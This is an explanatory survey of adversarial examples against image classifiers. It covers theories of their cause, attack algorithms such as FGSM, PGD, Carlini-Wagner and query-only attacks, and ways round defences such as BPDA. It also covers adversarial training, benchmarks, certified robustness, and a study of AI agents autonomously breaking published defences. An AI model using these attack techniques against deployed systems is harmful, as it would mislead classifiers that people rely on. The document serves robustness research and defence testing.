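A single training example can be enough for almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs, because the errors in the learned weights mostly cancel out on a new input. An attacker can change the input to align with those errors, so that they add up instead. Averaging over more training examples makes the errors smaller.

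Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when one example is just enough for accuracy, robustness requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a factor of log d. With fewer, no learning method can do much better than chance under attack. Their proof uses a single change that works against every learner, so it also implies that attacks transfer between models. Robustness is easier to learn when every feature is either +1 or −1, because a classifier can round each feature back to the nearer value and erase any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness.

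On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, against about 87% on clean ones. The 300 million synthetic images used to train RobustBench's leading model also fit this explanation. The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example is enough, given enough unlabelled ones.

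### Errors under ordinary noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connected adversarial inputs to a less surprising failure, the mistakes image classifiers make on pictures with visible random noise. For a linear classifier, the error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines an image's distance from the decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33σ away.

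With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, because the noise affects all 3,072 values. The nearest error is therefore more than twenty times closer to the original than the noisy images that revealed it.

Ford and colleagues found that for most test images the nearest error was about as far away as the linear formula predicted, even though neural networks have curved boundaries. Adversarial training also made networks more accurate on noisy images. Several discredited defences had not improved this accuracy, so Ford and colleagues recommended measuring it as a quick test of new defences.

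The link has exceptions. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes without doing better in noise, because its boundary was far from linear. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. The formula is also unreliable for decision trees, whose boundaries have sharp corners. A related theorem applies to every classifier. If 1% of the noisy versions of an image cause errors, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of an error, but the theorem gives no such bound for the clean image. None of this explains why classifiers make errors in noise.

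### Training on mislabelled images

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, blamed overfitting, which lets a classifier's decision boundary tilt until it lies close to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial changes contain useful information about the wrong class, which they should not if they only exploit accidents of overfitting.

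"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can use it to mislead the classifier. Training for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features.

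The main experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Give each training image a new target class, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A person now sees, say, a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat".
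5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy on those unaltered test images. The second collection contains photographs of animals in nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
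| altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels are the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible object would mislabel almost every test image. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to alter the images, accuracy with shifted labels was 5.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

They also built a training set containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. They started from unrelated images and adjusted the pixels until that network's second-to-last layer responded much as it did to the original training images. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was 48.2% accurate under attacks that changed each image by at most 0.25 in ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary network and 82.5% for an adversarially trained one. The choice of data therefore accounts for much of the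 weakness, though the new set did not provide the full benefit of adversarial training.

The journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. This weakens the result with shifted labels much less, because there robust features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also did well on correctly labelled test images. He argued that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. If so, good test accuracy is weaker evidence about the altered pixels than it first appears.

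In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial inputs that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such inputs exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls adversarial inputs that do not rely on non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

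Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful, arguing that a real feature should also help a model learn good general representations of images.

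The definitions are not specific to neural networks. Any classifier trained only for accuracy should learn the same fragile features, which would explain why digits altered to fool logistic regression so often fooled decision trees.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile features are useful, giving them up should reduce accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where this must happen. One strong feature matches the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by η towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one barely predicts the label on its own, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes them look exactly like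 those of the other class, so their average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

Any classifier with 99% accuracy has the same problem. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. The classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features. The attack creates the same contradiction in the other 95% of inputs, but with the weak features now indicating the wrong class. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

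Neither more data nor a shallower model would help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear SVM trained in the ordinary way gets over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it relies on the strong feature and gets 95% on both.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when the classes are far enough apart. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the closer class, and its score changes gradually between the classes. The task in Tsipras and colleagues' proof doesn't meet this condition because its classes overlap.

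Photographs that people can still recognise after an attack are probably closer to Yang and colleagues' case. But building the classifier they describe requires knowing where all possible members of each class lie, and a learner has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes tasks in which a linear learner reaches perfect accuracy and a perfectly robust classifier exists, yet learners can't find the robust one from the data. A measured loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, because it may reflect too little data or a poor training method.

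### Features that share neurons

A newer explanation applies specifically to neural networks. Researchers who study their inner workings think that a layer often represents more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature i is a direction vᵢ in the layer, with strength aᵢ. When the next layer reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features

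The second part is interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image network that computes scores for 1,000 classes from the outputs of 512 neurons. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the directions for 1,000 classes can't all be.

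Suppose feature directions overlap by 0.05. An ordinary image activates ten other features at strength 1, with mixed signs, so the interference is typically about 0.16. An attacker who changes 400 features by 0.1 each, all with the right signs, creates interference of 2. Many small effects add up, as in the linear account, but inside the network instead of at its input.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on the link between superposition and robustness, in toy models and in ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition can't explain every case, because the logistic regression model whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% had no hidden neurons for features to share, and neither did the spam filters.

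### Do the same changes affect people?

If adversarial changes contain real evidence about another class, people might respond to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adapted vision models to imitate the first stages of human sight, then made images that transferred strongly between them. The changes influenced which labels people chose when they had only a short time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that subtle changes affect human judgements. These shifts in people's choices are much weaker than a network's confident errors, but they suggest that some of the altered pixels are meaningful to people as well as to models.

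Other experiments asked people to guess the label a machine would give an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people's guesses and the machines' labels, even on images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. People can guess a machine's label without seeing the image that way, so these experiments are weaker evidence of shared perception than those in which people labelled the pictures themselves.

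## Attacks and defences for image classifiers since 2014

Whatever makes image networks fragile, exploiting it takes only a few lines of code. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes one gradient and takes one step. If L is the training loss, y the true label and ε the ℓ∞ budget, the altered input is

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the attack changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

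### One gradient-sign step

An invented classifier has three inputs and the score f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.35. A positive score means class +1, and for an input of that class the loss is log(1 + exp(−f(x))). The input is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and ε is 0.1.

1. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.35. The label is correct, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.587.
2. The gradient of the loss is the list of weights multiplied by −(1 − 0.587), which is (−0.83, 1.24, −0.41).
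3. The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so the attack subtracts 0.1 from the first and third inputs and adds 0.1 to the second.
4. The altered input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). Its score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the label is now wrong.

The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the limit for a linear classifier.

### Several steps within the budget

A network's gradient varies with the input, so a single long step can overshoot. Suppose the classifier also has one hidden unit, which adds 8 × max(0, x₂ − 0.36) to the score. This unit outputs zero at the original input, so the gradient is unchanged and FGSM moves to the same point. But there the unit adds 0.32, which raises the score to 0.07, and the attack fails.

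Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With α = 0.05, the attack on the three-input network goes like this:

| Step | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0.60, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.35 |
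| 1 | (0.55, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.07 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.35, 0.30) | −0.10 |

The second step brings the attack to the point where FGSM got stuck. The new gradient shows that raising x₂ now helps the classifier, so the attack lowers x₂ again. The update would also lower x₁ and x₃ further, but the projection prevents this.

Biggio and colleagues had already used repeated steps and a projection against PDF detectors in 2013. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack on image networks, usually started from a random point within the perturbation budget. They repeated the attack from many starting points and found that the runs ended at different inputs but with similar losses, so the choice of starting point makes little difference to the attack's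 strength. Inputs with much higher losses may still exist, but gradients rarely lead to them.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack and defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem Szegedy and colleagues had posed, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their main improvement was to replace the training loss with a quantity based directly on the network's scores Z, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

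minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max(Z_best other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

"Best other" is the highest-scoring class apart from t. If the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "ship", and the target is "cat", g is 2. It reaches zero when the score for "cat" equals the highest other score. The number κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the others, and a larger κ gives more confident errors that transfer better to other models. The attack searches for the smallest c that produces the target class. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which can take any value.

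The attack's first notable victim was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Both used a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature in training, such as 100, makes the probabilities less extreme. The temperature returns to 1 when the second network is used. On handwritten digits, this defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to 0.5%.

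Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The older attack had failed because of the temperature. A network trained at T = 100 compensates by learning scores about 100 times larger than usual. Scores of 3 and 1 become 300 and 100, and when T is set back to 1, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero too. The attacker then has no direction to follow, although the decision boundary is as close as before. Carlini and Wagner's function g uses the scores directly, so it still has a gradient.

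### Attacks that only query the model

Hiding the gradient is no obstacle to an attacker who never had it. If a service returns scores along with its labels, the attacker can estimate each entry of the gradient from two queries:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h in feature i) − L(x − h in feature i)] / 2h

A small colour image has 3,072 values, so one estimated gradient costs 6,144 queries. Attackers save queries by changing many pixels at once in a random direction u, measuring the effect on the loss, and averaging over n such directions:

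∇L ≈ (1/n) Σ [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] u / 2σ

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2019, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square of the image, shifts the colours inside it as far as the perturbation limit allows, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, described an attack on services that return only a label. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else, and moves towards the original in steps. Each step combines a random sideways move with a small move closer, and is kept only if the label still differs from the original's. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters also used only labels, but they could measure a linear filter's weights once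 and calculate the rest because its boundary is flat, whereas an image network's boundary curves, so the attack has to keep checking the label as it moves.

Defenders can make a model's answers less useful to attackers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) compares its own method with two others that an operator can add to a finished model. RND adds random noise to the input, and AAA alters the model's output. The test uses 1,000 photographs and four modified versions of Square Attack, since an attacker who suspects such a defence will change tactics. A defence that changes the model's scores but not its label gives no protection against an attacker who uses only labels.

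### Nine defences and their gradients

Distillation was an early case of gradient masking, which soon proved common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attack, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. Talluri (2026) counts all seven as broken in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing.

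Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and they had an answer to each.

The first is an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker applies the rounding when computing the model's output, but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This is a close approximation because rounding barely changes the image. Athalye and colleagues called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

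Some defences resize or crop each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one version may not help an attacker with the next. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradients over many random draws to find a change to the image that works for most of them.

Third, some defences pass the image through a long series of computations, such as an optimisation that searches for a similar "clean" image. Multiplying the slopes of these many steps together makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker replaces the search with a simpler function that gives the same answer. Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, was of this kind, and the attack on it succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits.

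Testers can check for signs of gradient masking. A many-step attack can do everything that a one-step attack does, so if the one-step attack succeeds more often, the gradients are misleading. The same is true if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, or if random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image, so failure is also a sign of masking.

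These tricks still work on new systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that shop on web pages containing altered images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 8.3% against one who used BPDA to get through it. With random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker averaged over just two draws of the noise. The test used so few pages that the 40.0% and 39.6% figures could each be off by more than ten points, but both drops are larger than that.

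### The rule of adaptive attacks

Researchers concluded from this history that a defence's robust accuracy means little unless somebody has tried to break the defence with an adaptive attack, one designed specifically for it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues made this a basic requirement in their 2019 guide to testing, and defenders began to report adaptive attacks of their own.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent conference defences they examined, cutting their accuracy far below what had been claimed. Most of the original papers had included some adaptive test, but the defenders had usually either adapted an existing attack to only one part of the defence or built an attack so complicated that it failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence,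 identifying the part it relied on and designing the simplest attack that overcame it.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues tested, kept only the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the input can abruptly change which values are kept, so the gradient at one point doesn't reliably predict how the output changes a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope from many random nearby points, as a black-box attacker would, and reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero.

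Defenders have an incentive to test their own defences with weak attacks, which make the defences look more robust. An unintentional bug in the attack code can have the same effect. Sabre's developers reported about three times the robustness of the best earlier work, and a leading security conference accepted the defence in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then modified the defence, but the new version contained a second bug, and changing one more line again removed the apparent robustness.

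Later analysis had overturned more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper says researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence publishable, so attack papers cover eight, ten or thirteen at a time. A defence may therefore have no published attack simply because nobody has tried to break it.

### Adversarial training

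Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that did not depend on masking both used adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early version in 2014, mixing FGSM images into the training data. This reduced a digit network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues turned the idea into a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

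The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change δ for each training image. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average loss E on those altered images. Earlier minimax classifiers had the same structure, but their designers could write down the opponent's best move exactly. For a network nobody can, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images and run several PGD steps on each, using the current weights.
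2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the altered images held fixed.
3. Update the weights, and start again with new images.

Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring how δ depends on the weights in step 2, provided the inner search has found the maximum. In that case, a small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss only directly, not through δ.

The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Madry and colleagues trained the same large network for CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured its accuracy at ε = 8/255:

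| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| on FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| on PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than ordinary images, but had no resistance to PGD. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and the network had learned to infer the label from that change. It had also learned to make its gradient useless to a single-step attack. PGD follows the gradient through many steps, which makes both tricks harder to learn.

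Adversarial training survived later attacks because it adds no separate component that an attacker can remove. It produces an ordinary network with different weights, which doesn't round, randomise or filter the input, so an attacker can differentiate it directly. When Athalye and colleagues attacked Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, they measured a robust accuracy of 47%, close to the original claim, and a stronger set of attacks in 2020 lowered that figure only to 44%. The modest original claim also left less to disprove, since Madry and colleagues had reported that the model failed on more than half of its inputs under attack.

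Adversarial training requires more computation than ordinary training. With ten PGD steps per image, a common choice, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Madry and colleagues also found that small networks with enough capacity for ordinary training could fail to learn anything useful from adversarial training. The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When each model faced its worst attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

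Even adversarial training can mask gradients. TRADES, a popular variant, trains on ordinary and altered images together to lose less accuracy on ordinary ones. Talluri cites evidence that it masks gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and the balance between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training methods therefore still need adaptive tests.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

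Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may get different results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual training loss, and it shortens its steps automatically when progress stalls.
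- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, described below.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where masking stops the other three.

The second loss guards against the problem that defeated attacks on distilled networks. It is

−(z_y − z_best other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. For correct-class scores of 3 against 1 and 0, it is −2/3. Multiply all three scores by 100 and it is still −2/3, so a network can't hide by inflating its scores.

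Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In every case but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

Which defences look good depends on how strong the test is. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and then added various modules meant to suppress fragile features. The table compares the network alone with the same network using either CAS, an older module, or A3, their own.

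| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Adversarial training only | With CAS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 48.19% | 50.20% | 52.33% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

CAS appears to help slightly under 20 steps of PGD, but it makes the network worse under AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from making PGD less effective. An attack designed for A3 might remove some of the remaining 3 points.

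RobustBench, the leaderboard built around AutoAttack, tries to limit this problem by restricting which models it accepts. A model must generally have usable gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation while classifying. RobustBench argues that a fixed test is accurate for most models that meet these conditions.

A fixed test can be badly wrong outside its limits. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov et al. (2025) tried to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack. They put a small extra network in front of a classifier, with a direct connection that carried the image past it, and combined several such models at random. The front end was differentiable and contained none of the usual obstacles to gradient attacks. With an adversarially trained classifier behind it, the combination scored 90.8% under the full AutoAttack,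 far above any genuine record on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack reduced this to 18.2%. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by preventing one part of the loss from overwhelming another.

### The best robust models

The highest AutoAttack scores listed in *VanillaBench* in July 2026 for four standard tests all come from one method. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

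| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step added to a network after adversarial training. The step replaces values inside the network that are close to a feature's average with that average. This removes much of the effect of small adversarial changes but little information from ordinary images. The method produced the current record when applied to the CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and it raised the best ImageNet score from 59.56% to 62.12%.

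Discarding small variations can also mask gradients. *MeanSparse* acknowledges this and includes black-box and adaptive tests, which is more than many defences offered. But its improvement on CIFAR-10 is only 1.57 points, which a better attack could erase. The much larger rise, from 44% for Madry and colleagues' model to almost 74%, came from bigger networks, more data and better training, and doesn't depend on discarding small variations.

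Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has since stopped or moved elsewhere. According to *VanillaBench*, the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. The record results also apply only to small changes to each image. On ImageNet, whose images are closest to what a working camera sees, the best model gets more than a third of photographs wrong when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

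### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* also measured how much less accurate 186 robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The last two columns of the table show the average gap in percentage points.

| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
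| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The first gap, between 7.7 and 29.5 points, reflects differences in model design and training data as well as the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary model for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%, but it has a more powerful design than most robust models, and some leading ordinary models also learned from hundreds of millions of extra images. WideResNets, the networks popular in robustness research, reach only about 95% or 96% on CIFAR-10 even with ordinary training, so about four points of a robust WideResNet's gap have nothing to do with robustness. Comparing it with an ordinary WideResNet removes those points and gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy.

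That estimate is rough, because nobody has published results from ordinary training for many of the networks. In 94 of 184 matches, *VanillaBench* used a related network instead. For example, the leading ℓ2 model scores 0.17 points above its match, but the match is a much smaller network, so the result doesn't show that the model became robust without losing accuracy.

The stand-ins seem to have caused an error for CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* puts the top model 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match scores 95.34%. This is the figure it gives for that network on CIFAR-10, and is far above the 80.75% it lists for a similar network on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. Ten models with exact matches trail by 14.0 points on average, which is more believable. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary models used an older training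 recipe than the best available, so the true gap there may be larger than 8.5 points.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved by only about 3.5 points. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10.

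### AI agents as attackers

Designing adaptive attacks is necessary but slow, and software might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from 612,495 papers, used a naive Bayes filter to find those about attacks on machine learning, and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, and they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear.

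In a study by Carlini and colleagues, AI agents received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and had to return altered images. An agent broke the defence if accuracy on these images was less than half the accuracy on the originals. The researchers had the agents follow the steps a human expert would take: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to PGD. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, got 31 running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and PGD on 11.

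Most of the agents' failures were programming failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When an agent did get a usable gradient, its attack usually succeeded. Masked gradients caused some of the remaining failures. For example, when an operation had no slope, one agent used the sum of the pixels as a made-up gradient, which did not help the attack.

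In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise defences and 37% of the real ones. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercise defences, 75% and 79%, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

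Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have memorised. Carlini and colleagues thought this mattered little, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results. The scores are also old, since Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the project's public record of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts failed at long programming tasks, and agents have since become much better at these, so 37% probably understates what current agents could do.

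## Proofs of robustness since 2017

A model that withstands every published attack may still fail against the next one. By 2018 this had happened so often that some researchers wanted proofs of robustness instead. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that a strong attack can miss an error even in a small network. The network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly under an attack with 200 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found an altered image, within the same perturbation budget of 0.1, that the network classified as a 2.

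A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's label for one input. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover larger changes, changes measured with a different distance metric, or other inputs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack.

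Robustness is easy to prove for a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The label cannot change if the score is further from zero than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Robustness is harder to prove for neural networks because their hidden units switch on and off as the input changes.

### Exact verification

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") and replace a negative one with zero (the unit is "off"). For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is linear, and standard software can check whether any permitted input gives a wrong output. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that this checking problem is NP-complete, and the integer programs that Kantchelian and colleagues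 wrote for tree ensembles have a similar worst case.

Reluplex is designed to avoid checking most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, which adjusts variables until they satisfy a set of linear constraints. Reluplex allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs them. If the same unit needs five repairs, the program splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off. It also calculates limits on each unit's input, since a unit whose input can't be negative is always on. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it often needed no further splits.

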